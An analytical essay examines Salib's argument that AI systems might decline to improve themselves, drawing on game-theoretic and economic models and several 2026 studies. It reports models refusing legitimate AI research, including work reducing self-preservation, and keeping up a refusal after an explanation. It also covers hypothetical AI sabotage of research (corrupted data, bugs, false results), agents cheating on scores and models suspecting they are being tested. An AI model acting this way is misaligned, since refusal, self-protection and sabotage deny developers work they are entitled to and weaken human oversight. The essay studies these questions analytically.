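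The two systems could instead share a single objective function, so that anything that raises one's score raises the other's. Retraining does this with only one system, since the AI changes its own parameters and becomes the successor. Salib thinks both methods fail because of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns to pursue something that coincided with reward during training instead of what the objective function rewards. The paper clip AI may have come to value bending metal. Its successor, trained with the same function, may find that casting is more efficient and come to value that. The successor would make more paper clips, but an AI that values bending would see this as a waste of metal.

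Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a virtual environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The experiment is good evidence that a learned goal can differ from the intended one, but much weaker evidence that two systems trained with the same formula would differ enough to become enemies.

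The AI can't solve this by copying its real goals instead of the formula, because training leaves those goals spread over billions of parameters. To copy them, it would first have to interpret its own network, which is one of the main unsolved problems in aligning AI with people.

Making exact copies requires no new training, but Salib still sees two dangers. The first is that large groups, such as corporations, often act against the goals of their members. The second is that if the AI values only the metal that it bends itself, each copy will want to do the bending. Salib expects such self-centered goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not for what others do. But this reasoning doesn't show how the learned goal applies to copies, which the AI may never have encountered in training.

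Salib concedes that faster hardware is a limited and fairly safe form of improvement. To get it, the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing. He adds that a large gain in speed could itself change what a system values. A human brain simulated at very high speed would face different choices from the original and find the physical world frustratingly slow.

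The argument is therefore strongest for new training and weakest for changes that don't alter the network. This roughly matches Tadepalli's distinction between capability and efficiency, since teaching a model new research tasks usually takes more training, while making it cheaper to run often does not. An AI that followed Salib's reasoning might help improve efficiency but refuse to help improve capability. Progress would then stall, as in Tadepalli's model, unless people extended the AI's capability themselves.

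### Which ability comes first

An AI has reason not to improve itself only if it can see the risk from a more capable AI and has no way to remove that risk. Salib therefore considers three abilities an AI could gain: improving itself, seeing this risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals. These abilities could appear in six orders, and he rates each order by how dangerous it seems for people.

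| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it solves alignment | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
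| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

These ratings are not quite consistent. If aligning the result and recognizing the risk both come before improvement, their order makes no difference, because by the time the AI can improve itself, it can do so safely and has no reason to wait. Yet Salib rates one of these orders low and the other high. Later in the paper he groups them as cases of unrestrained improvement, which makes more sense. A long pause requires a period in which the AI can improve itself and sees the risk but can't yet align the result.

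Salib thinks such a period is likely because he expects easier abilities to appear before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must also know enough about machine learning to go beyond the state of the art. Alignment is harder still because only a few of the many ways to build a capable AI produce an aligned one, so a search for those few would probably turn up dangerous improvements first.

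People seem to have acquired the abilities in that order. Anyone who has seen *Terminator 2* understands the risk, only a few researchers can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could explain why one AI might fear another but was not very good at machine-learning research.

The example of GPT-4 shows a gap in the argument. A model can explain a risk when asked, yet never apply the explanation to its own work. A system can also improve AI with no conception of its own goals, for example by trying thousands of training settings and keeping the best. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that people might use such narrow systems to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger. He doesn't count it as self-improvement because his paper replies to arguments about AIs that pursue goals, but these systems still speed up the improvement of AI.

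Given this likely order, Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People and AIs would then be working on alignment with about the same ability, and people would have a fair chance of solving it first. But people could also waste the opportunity by pushing AI past human level themselves, or by letting millions of human-level AIs work together freely.

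Salib finds some comfort even in the other orders. AI is likely to solve alignment before it can improve itself only if alignment is the easier problem. If it is, people should be close to solving alignment too, because they can already improve AI.

This assumes the two alignment problems are equally hard. An AI needs a successor that keeps the AI's own goals, whatever they are, and people need one that serves human interests. An AI could also experiment on copies of itself, which people can't do. If these advantages are large, AI might learn to align its successors long before people learn to align AI, and the pause would be short.

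### Gans's model

The economist Joshua Gans had already used a formal model to argue that an AI might restrain itself. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) assumes an economy without trade or law, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. In this model, a maker loses control of a new AI if the AI has different interests, is stronger than the maker, and wants more than the maker and everyone weaker own together.

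Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in it. Under these assumptions, a paper clip AI with no power of its own would never switch on a power specialist, because the specialist would use all available resources to gain more power and leave none for paper clips. Telling the specialist to stop once it had enough power wouldn't help, because it could never be certain that it had enough.

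The same AI would switch on a research specialist, which in the model has no power to take anything. The research specialist would have its own reasons not to switch on a power specialist. Gans concludes that AIs would keep doing research but get their resources through voluntary trade.

Gans's AI builds research AIs, while the AI Salib describes refuses to build a more capable researcher. They differ because Gans assumes that a research AI stays powerless however good it gets. If skill at research also brings power, as Salib expects, Gans's AI would have to refuse to build them too.

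The model assumes that an AI can improve only by making narrower AIs that specialize in gaining power, and that it can't solve alignment. Salib considers both assumptions highly debatable. Gans recognized both problems. He wrote that he could not answer in his paper whether an AI that reprogrammed itself could commit the new version to its old goals, and that the danger to people returns if it could. Salib tries to answer that question with his cases of retraining and shared objectives. His six orders also allow for AIs that solve alignment.

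### Improvements that seem safe

Commenters on an early version of Salib's paper argued that an AI could far exceed human ability without putting its goals at risk. It could run on faster processors, add to its knowledge of the world, or train narrow AIs to use as tools. It could also make copies of itself that work on one task and are then deleted. Salib replied that safer changes like these are less likely to transform an AI's abilities.

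An AI may be able to speed up AI research without making riskier changes to itself. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, faster thinking alone speeds up AI research several-fold. Faster thinking could also help an AI solve alignment sooner, after which it could make the riskier changes.

Another suggestion was to improve in small steps, check the result each time and restore a backup if the goals have changed. But a version with changed goals has no reason to want the backup restored, so the old version has to stay in control during the check. Small errors also add up. If each round has a 95 percent chance of preserving the goals, the chance that they survive ten rounds is only about 60 percent. At 99 percent per round it is about 90 percent, which many agents might accept.

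A more troubling reply is that some goals are easier to pass on than others. Counting paper clips is simpler than weighing everything people care about, so an AI with a simple goal could more easily ensure that its successor shared that goal. Salib's argument would then apply to AIs with complicated, humanlike values but only weakly to the paper clip AI.

Goal misgeneralization partly answers this, since a simple formula can produce a messy learned goal that the AI can't read. But the reply also works if AIs differ in caution for any other reason, because the least cautious will build successors first. A few of them would be enough to keep the process going, provided they had enough computing power.

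### Whether waiting pays

Salib's cautious AI waits until it has solved alignment, so it has to expect that it will still be able to build a successor later. Suppose that building one now would have a 20 percent chance of preserving its goals, and that waiting for better methods would raise this to 90 percent. If the AI would lose everything by missing its chance to build, waiting is better only if the probability that it can still build later is above 22 percent (0.2 divided by 0.9).

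A single AI with no rivals would probably pass that test, but a model that its developer plans to replace within months might not. Its position is even worse if the company responds to a refusal by giving the work to another model, because the successor then arrives anyway.

AI companies justify their own race in the same way. Salib suggests that the race may be a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all hold back but nobody wants to hold back alone. He argues that AIs could solve this problem more easily than people and jointly resist further improvement. They might be able to show each other their plans, copies of one system might reason alike, and there might be very few AIs involved at first. The last point looks weak now that several companies have models of similar ability and can run many copies of each.

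### Obedient systems and systems without lasting goals

Developers also influence what a model objects to. Anthropic, for example, has published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave, which includes a requirement not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. If a model declined to help develop its successor, its developer could train it to stop declining.

Such training might fail, for instance by teaching the model to comply only in situations that look like training. Even if it works, it doesn't rule out every objection. A model can openly decline a task without undermining human oversight. An AI that fully shared its developer's goals would also have reason to object if it thought its successor would not share them. In that case its reluctance would protect people as well.

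Salib's argument assumes an AI with goals for what happens after its successor exists, and many AI systems may have no such goals. A model that aims only to finish its current task would not have this reason to decline if the task were to train a better model. Companies would like agents that can pursue a research project for weeks, which may require more stable goals. But an agent can persist with a project without having any goals for what happens after it ends.

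Some people have acted out the AI's side of the argument in tabletop exercises, where players take the roles of companies, governments and AIs in a possible future. One participant said that all the AIs in their exercise were misaligned and basically refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. In another exercise, the American AI stopped working on capabilities until people it trusted ran the laboratory.

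These exercises are very weak evidence about real AI systems. The players were people who probably already knew the arguments about AI risk. Their roles gave them lasting goals and an understanding of the danger, which real systems may lack. People are also more likely to retell a game that ended surprisingly. At most, the exercises show that people readily think of the argument when they imagine being a misaligned AI.

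### Whether AI can align its successors yet

By 2026, AI was helping to build its successors and, by METR's estimate, was the main reason for Anthropic's faster progress. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction of a plateau, because current systems still need people for the most open-ended research. But so far, progress has sped up as AI has become more capable.

How long a plateau would last depends on how soon AI can align a successor. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested part of that ability. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's beliefs, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30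 minutes on one chip, received the model's scores and tried again.

The agents reduced all ten failures. In every case, the top-scoring method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

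The comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts on each failure, which favors lucky scores. Still, an AI that wanted to align a successor could also make many attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The agents' conduct is also evidence about their goals. They cheated in 2.4 percent of attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. They broke the rules to do better at the work, whereas a reluctant AI would have put in less effort. The copies also seemed to benefit from each other's results. When Chen and colleagues stopped them from sharing, their progress on flattery fell by about a quarter. The researchers ran this test only once, so the drop may be partly chance, but it gives no sign of the rivalry between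 copies that Salib worried about.

One experiment comes closer to the situation in his paper because the AI worked on a model more capable than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. After training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through the full training, scored 72 percent.

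The gap in ability was small. Opus was two points ahead on Epoch's index, equivalent to less than half a doubling of computation at the rate Cunningham and colleagues use. Sonnet also had a much easier problem than Salib's AI, because people had specified the behavior they wanted and built the audit that measured it. An AI trying to preserve its own goals would have to know what they were and predict how its successor would behave once it was strong enough to ignore its predecessor. An audit of present behavior might not reveal that later behavior.

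Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability as the work gets harder. Serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test would take far longer than 30 minutes. Feedback on capability is easier to get. If they are right, Salib was probably right to put alignment last.

Many questions about alignment have no benchmark, so an AI would have to judge which approach was likely to work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this skill. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with researchers 60 percent of the time. Almost all of the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models at general agentic work.

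The result is less clear than it looks, because the researchers often disagreed with each other too. At first they agreed only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they had discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgments that researchers felt strongly about. The 92 pairs of proposals in the final test also had to differ clearly in score. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done very badly on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

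Poor judgment would prolong Salib's pause only if the AI knew its judgment was poor. An AI that was too confident in its alignment method would build the successor.

### Evidence of models objecting

An AI may be unhelpful with AI research because its developer has limited it, rather than because it objects. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash against Anthropic for not telling users when its limits on Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI development took effect. Users could have mistaken the weaker answers for Claude's own reluctance. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible.

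The closest thing to direct evidence is a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models from 2025 in a simulated AI company and asked them to help with research on AI models. Another AI played the users and simulated the output of computer commands. The researchers tested whether the models would secretly do bad work and found no case of it. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part.

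Some of their reasons resemble Salib's. They objected to research that would reduce a model's tendency to preserve itself, which they sometimes called valid and important. They also objected to training themselves, but there they said the work needed proper human approval and oversight, and didn't mention any danger to their own goals.

Souly and colleagues varied whether the AI was doing research on itself or on a different model. If it refused because it wanted to avoid being changed or replaced, it should have refused more often when the research was on itself, but overall it did not. This is the most direct test of Salib's mechanism so far, and the result is evidence against it. It doesn't completely rule out self-protection, because an AI might have expected the other model to replace it anyway.

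The purpose of the research mattered much more. The two models refused far less often when the aim was to make a model better at mathematics, write better tests or fix errors in using tools. These are the tasks that contribute to an intelligence explosion, and an AI following Salib's reasoning should worry about them most. The test itself caused some of the remaining refusals. The AI playing the user had instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made a harmless task questionable, for example by changing work on mathematics into teaching a model to do students' homework.

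Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern, so the behavior probably depends on how a company trains a particular model. The behavior was also easy to weaken. When models working without a user tried to finish without doing the task, automatic reminders sometimes got them to comply after two or three rounds. The Opus 4.5 preview refused slightly less often when it could reason before answering, whereas Salib would expect more thought to make an AI more cautious. In some cases it considered refusing and then decided that it was overthinking the wider implications.

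The models may have behaved differently because they suspected they were being tested. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 27 percent of cases without reasoning and 36 percent with reasoning, and the Opus preview did so in 13 and 17 percent. However, Sonnet also refused twice during the institute's ordinary work, though neither request would have made an AI more capable. It declined to format some text for the study because it didn't want to help with research on deception or harmful capabilities. It also objected to editing transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use, but agreed after a researcher explained in writing why the work was important. The Opus preview read the same explanation and still refused.

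## Whether the choices of AIs can be studied apart from difficulty and resources

The UK institute's experiment measured how often models refused to help with AI research, but not how much their refusals would slow the research down. Salib deliberately leaves out the size of the slowdown too. He expects AIs to avoid improving themselves, but not because it would be "technically impossible, or even difficult". He assumes that an AI could improve itself and asks whether it would choose to.

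In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made the opposite simplification. He recommended "explicitly factoring out" the possibility that an AI would not want to improve as fast as it can, and asked how fast it could improve if it tried.

Salib's simplification lets him reach a conclusion before anyone has measured how hard AI research is. Yudkowsky hoped his would let people study growth without being experts on AI goals or international politics. He also wanted to stop a circular argument, in which someone dismisses an intelligence explosion because monitoring would prevent it, then dismisses a failure of monitoring because an explosion is impossible.

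Yudkowsky studied growth first because, if an AI that tried as hard as it could would still improve slowly, there would be little point in designing one that held back. An estimate of the top speed is also more useful by itself than a finding about motives, because a limit for a fully willing AI is also a limit for every less willing one. A finding about motives could make the top speed irrelevant, if it showed that no AI would take part in self-improvement, but it can't be converted into months or years without some model of the research.

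### Reasons to study motives alone

Salib justifies studying AIs' choices separately on the grounds that his question is conditional. He claims that self-improvement is somewhat unlikely "even conditional on it becoming possible", and one can assess that claim without knowing when self-improvement will become possible. If it never becomes possible, the claim is irrelevant but not false.

Bostrom's equation supports another argument, which Salib doesn't use. AIs that refuse completely contribute nothing, whatever the recalcitrance, so anyone who expects complete refusal can ignore technical difficulty when estimating how much AIs will contribute to progress. The argument fails for partial refusal, because an AI that gives half its effort could still produce very fast progress if recalcitrance is low.

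Uncertainty about the technical quantities may also be a reason to study AIs' motives first, but it doesn't show that those quantities are irrelevant to what AIs will choose. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of *σ*, the ease of replacing computing power with research labor, ranged from about zero to 2.58. A study of motives that waited for a settled value might come too late to affect how developers train their models. However, AIs' motives are hardly better known than *σ*.

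A more practical argument is that developers can change an AI's motives more easily than they can make ideas easier to find. Yudkowsky thought a competent enough designer could build an agent that prefers not to improve at full speed, although he expected this preference to be hard to specify. Developers can also remove an AI's reluctance. The online essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, written partly for future AI systems, concedes that companies could retrain a model until it stopped refusing, or punish it for refusing. A commenter adds that an irresponsible developer could overcome refusals with safety techniques meant to catch deliberately bad work.

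AIs' motives are worth studying early, but the case for studying them alone is weaker because developers can retrain reluctant models. A developer has much more reason to retrain a model whose refusals double the length of every project than one whose refusals barely slow it down. How reluctant AIs remain would then depend on how much their reluctance slows development, which depends partly on difficulty and resources.

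### Where difficulty and resources come back in

Salib's argument still relies partly on technical difficulty. The plateau he predicts depends on AIs learning to improve themselves before they learn to align a successor, and he infers this order from the "comparative difficulty" of the two abilities. In a footnote, he considers whether the order could also depend on how much effort goes into each problem, and replies that work on the harder problems is usually also work on the easier ones.

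If he is right, spending can't easily reverse the order, but it can change the length of the pause. A cautious AI would wait longer for a way to align its successor at a company that put nearly all of its chips into capability than at one that divided them equally between capability and alignment.

The difficulty of alignment also depends on how much more capable each AI is than the one that built it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, another online essay, suggests that human-level AIs might first build a slightly more capable successor that they could still trust. This is possible only if AI can improve in small steps. If the next useful gain requires a far larger training run, even the smallest available step may be large, and a cautious AI would have more reason to fear taking it.

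Which kind of improvement is easiest matters for the same reason. In a reply to a comment on his 2023 version, Salib suggested that self-improvement in the relevant sense means changes that could plausibly alter a model's goals in unplanned ways. An AI would unsurprisingly want to avoid self-improvement defined this way, so the important question is how much progress comes from such changes. A cautious AI could help with most of the easiest gains if they come from faster processors and better code for running models, but with few of them if they come from new training runs.

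Whoever controls the chips also limits what an AI can choose. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes trying a small version of recursive self-improvement as an ordinary user, by asking a commercial AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did the whole job from one prompt, and when Conitzer asked for a better version, it tried many improvements, apparently with some success. The new model was still far less capable than the AI that built it, which didn't surprise Conitzer, given how small it was. The AI did everything Conitzer asked, but an ordinary user gets too little computing power to build a rival to a leading model.

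A developer can therefore stop a willing AI from improving itself by withholding chips, and can get around an unwilling one by giving its chips to another model. Gans models a related limit. His AI has to spend resources to gain power, and it gets those resources from weaker agents. It stops gaining power when the next increase requires more resources than it can take from them, even if it is willing to continue.

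A shortage of chips can also affect whether an AI is willing to help with the research. Salib mentions that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. A company with plenty of spare chips could keep its old models running at little cost, but when chips are scarce, a successor is more likely to displace the model that helped build it. The shortage would then both slow the research and give an AI that wanted to keep running another reason to refuse. Estimating the shortage and the AI's willingness separately would miss this connection.

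Besides withholding effort, AIs could make progress harder for people. Salib suggests that AIs opposed to further progress might corrupt research teams' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware or produce false results that lead to dead ends. People would have to do more work for each gain, so an outside observer might conclude that ideas had become harder to find.

Yudkowsky's separation has similar gaps. He compares an intelligence explosion to an early nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium bricks that physicists controlled with neutron-absorbing rods. They could calculate how the pile would behave and then decide where to put the rods, because uranium doesn't act to resist control. But Yudkowsky points out that a rational agent looks for ways around obstacles. Depending on its preferences, it might steal poorly defended computing power, so the resources available to it would depend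 partly on its goals.

### What half effort costs

The same reluctance among AIs can slow one laboratory much more than another. Suppose one round of improvement needs 6 months of research at human speed, followed by 4 months of training. If AIs speed up the research tenfold, it takes 0.6 months and the round takes 4.6. If they give half their effort and speed it up only fivefold, the research takes 1.2 months and the round takes 5.2. The table compares this laboratory with one where training takes only 0.4 months.

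| Training time | Round at full effort | Round at half effort | Round if AIs refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.6 months | 5.2 months (13% longer) | 10 months |
| 0.4 months | 1 month | 1.6 months (60% longer) | 6.4 months |

Halving the effort doubles the research time. At full effort, research takes 13 percent of the round in the first laboratory and 60 percent in the second, so the rounds become 13 percent and 60 percent longer.

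The difference compounds with each round. In three years, the first laboratory would complete seven rounds at full effort or six at half effort, while the second would complete 36 or 22. If each round improves the AI by 20 percent, half effort leaves the first laboratory's AI 17 percent less capable than full effort would, and the second laboratory's 92 percent less capable.

Interviews with the AIs about their goals could give identical results in both laboratories, but how much their answers matter also depends on how long training takes. If the AIs worked at half effort, the developer might make up for it by running twice as many copies, but only if it has enough chips and the copies can divide the work.

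### One project or many

The effect of a refusal also depends on how many projects are near the front. If one project is far ahead and its AI has a 90 percent chance of refusing, AI-driven progress at the frontier has a 90 percent chance of stopping. If ten projects are level and their AIs also each have a 90 percent chance of refusing, but decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is about 35 percent. Similar training might make their decisions less independent, which would raise that figure.

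Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about whether to expect one leading project or many. Most of their exchange took place on blogs in 2008 and is collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that improves its tools, uses them to make better ones, and keeps the best secret until it can dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.

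But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools don't seem to have made his team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason to expect a small team of AIs to do what UberTool could not.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left the minds of their users almost unchanged. He argued that throughout history people had improved their products and occasionally their methods, but not the design of their brains. An AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking would directly improve the process that produced its improvements.

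Hanson doubted that this was the decisive difference. He estimated that farming and industry had sped up growth about as much as the arrival of humans had, and neither began with a change in how people think. He also pointed out that an AI able to change itself might not know which changes would help.

In 2013 Yudkowsky described his dispute with Hanson as one about whether improvements spread. Discoveries cross borders and other countries catch up easily, so the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead. Early humans pulled away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees' gene pool. Yudkowsky expected AI to be more like the human case. He thought a project with only a week's lead could stop its rivals from catching up if its AI improved fast enough in that week. He admitted that he had moved some way toward Hanson's view because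 open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing algorithms.

More recent evidence also favors Hanson, at least for laboratories run by people. Reasoning models, for example, spread from OpenAI to Anthropic within months. Yudkowsky's argument is about a stage when AI does the research much faster, so advances that take months to spread might then spread too slowly to matter.

The AIs' goals affect the answer too. Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between competitors, such as leaks of information and shared technical standards. Yudkowsky added that competitors who share values are more likely to share information. He also argued that an AI would have no reason to sell a sufficiently powerful discovery to a rival with different goals. So the AIs' motives help determine how many projects stay near the front, which in turn helps determine how much any one AI's motives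 matter.

It also matters whether an AI can be cautious without falling behind less careful rivals. Yudkowsky expected that a project whose AI had to prove each change safe would probably be delayed for a long time, which would put it at a significant disadvantage. A commenter on the refusal essay guesses that a lead of a few months would make up for such care.

Who is right depends on whether growth is exponential or faster. Suppose the careful project starts out twice as capable as its rival but, at any given level of ability, improves at only 80 percent of the rival's rate. If growth is exponential and the rival doubles its ability every 3 months, it catches up after 15 months. If growth follows the steepest case of Bostrom's equation and the rival's first doubling takes 3 months, the equation predicts infinite ability for the careful project after 3.75 months and for the rival after 6.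 The careful project can keep its lead in the second case because the lead grows faster than its slower rate of improvement can reduce it.

### Self-improvement or trade

In Hanson's picture, an AI gets most of its improvements from the wider economy, while in Yudkowsky's the leading AI makes most of its own. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* extends Bostrom's equation to an AI that can do both. The AI needs software *S*, which it writes itself, and hardware *H*, which it buys with money it earns by working for others. Its intelligence increases with *S*^*α* *H*^*β*, where the exponents represent how much each input matters. It spends a share *A* of its effort on software and the rest on earning money.

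If *E* is the total effort so far, and *b* and *c* are the amounts of software and hardware that each unit of effort provides, the AI wants to make

$$(bAE)^{\alpha}\,\bigl(c(1-A)E\bigr)^{\beta}$$

as large as possible. The best share is

$$A = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If software and hardware matter equally, the AI should spend half its effort on each. The constants *b* and *c* drop out, so the split is the same whether hardware is cheap or expensive. If hardware prices fall steadily, the AI should spend somewhat less than this share on software, because falling prices keep making hardware the better purchase. Hoffman concludes that the share wouldn't change, but the derivation treats the price as fixed during each short step.

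If the share is close to 1, an AI could grow almost independently of the economy, as Yudkowsky expected. If it is close to zero, the AI would grow largely by trading, which is closer to Hanson's view. At one half, a project could gain a lead through secret software and still depend on others for chips. The number of winners also depends on whether projects license their algorithms. Hoffman points out that if they do so for a fee, anyone can assemble a leading AI whenever it is profitable, so a single winner is unlikely.

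If an AI project can instead pay for all the hardware it needs with outside money, such as loans, its AI can work on software full time. AI companies are in between, since they buy chips partly with investors' money and partly with revenue from their models.

Hoffman doesn't consider reluctant AIs, but the model can be used to find when reluctance can be studied apart from difficulty and resources. If the AI withholds half of its effort from each activity, the best division of effort between them stays the same and progress takes twice as long, whatever the exponents. Similarly, Hoffman notes that when companies pay some of their revenue to investors, the same division applies to whatever they reinvest.

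An AI that followed Salib's reasoning would be more selective, because buying hardware would be less risky for it than changing its software. If it spends only 10 percent of its effort on software and the exponents add up to 1, growth is exponential.

| Weight of software (*α*) | Best share of effort for software | Growth rate with a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 91% of the maximum |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% of the maximum |
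| 0.75 | 75% | 30% of the maximum |

The same caution reduces the growth rate by 9 percent in the first case and by 70 percent in the last. Here motives can't be separated from the technical facts, because the AI is avoiding one kind of work and the exponents determine how much that work matters.

### Two parties deciding whether to start

Conitzer analyzes an earlier choice, in which two parties, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a party a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to both parties. If both start and the risks add up, each party's result is as follows.

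| | Other party starts | Other party doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| This party starts | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| This party doesn't start | −*r* | 0 |

Starting changes a party's own result by 1 − *r* whatever the other party does, so the party should start if *r* is below 1. With *r* at 1/4, both start and each gains 1/2. With *r* at 3/4, both still start but each loses 1/2, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma because both would have been better off if neither had started. With *r* at 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a party that cares only about itself.

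The risks of two attempts might not add together. For example, if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, two attempts are no more dangerous than one. With *r* at 3/2, a party that expects the other to hold back should also hold back. But if it expects the other to start, it loses 3/2 by holding back and only 1/2 by starting. It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to start, as in the stag hunt that Salib mentions.

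Conitzer compares AI developers to two neighbors in a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, candles lit by either neighbor will burn it down, so someone whose neighbor already lights candles may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it strange that the neighbors would end up in this situation when they could both leave the candles unlit. Perhaps they got used to small, safe candles, and now only large ones are available. AI developers may likewise be continuing a race that began when the systems were much less dangerous.

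Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two versions. If a second attempt adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and a stag hunt when it is between 1 and 2. Above 2, neither party has reason to start. The difference between the two games matters for policy because in a stag hunt each party has reason to hold back if it is confident the other will, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it would still gain by breaking an agreement.

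The game separates choices from difficulty quite well, because *r* and the amount of overlap between the risks cover everything technical. People still have to estimate those numbers, and Conitzer saw how hard that is. At an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, in October 2026, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. Its suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

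Conitzer thinks the group could not agree on when to start because its members had different ideas of how far the process would go. It might produce a stronger version of today's AI that mostly stays in the digital world, AI that runs factories and robots in ways people can follow, or AI whose thinking people can't follow at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly concludes that, without coordination, whether states start depends on how likely they are to lose control.

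AIs asked to do the work could face a similar game. A commenter on the refusal essay points out that an AI might expect another company's AI to go ahead if it refuses. But the AI could gain much less than its developer from taking part, because the developer's better product would be the AI's replacement. A developer that punishes refusal in effect raises the AI's benefit from taking part. Another commenter argues that more capable AIs would be more certain about how real the danger is, and so might coordinate more easily than people. If they became certain that the danger was small, they would lose their reason to refuse.

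### When a joint model is needed

Researchers can study AIs' motives separately to answer a conditional question, such as whether a certain kind of training makes models refuse less often. Such a study can also support a forecast if AIs' willingness changes the speed of every part of the process by the same factor and doesn't depend on difficulty or resources. One researcher could then estimate the speed if AIs gave full effort, and another could estimate the fraction of full effort they would give. Multiplying the two would give the actual speed.

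A joint model is needed if AIs refuse only some kinds of work, if developers respond to refusals, or if an AI's decision depends on its rivals. Gans (*AI & Society*, 2026) shows that such a model is possible, though only under strong assumptions. In his model, an AI's choice depends on its resources and power as well as its goals.

Liu and colleagues recommend studying together the gains from each generation, the time and resources each one takes, and how well progress transfers to other fields. Their list covers difficulty and resources but not whether the AIs cooperate. Researchers could add cooperation by recording how often models refuse each kind of research task and how much each task contributes to the next generation.

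The breakdown by task would matter because models can refuse some tasks more often than others, as they did in the UK institute's tests. If later models also refused to help weaken a model's self-preservation more often than they refused to help improve its mathematics, they would slow some research on controlling AI more than research on making it more capable.
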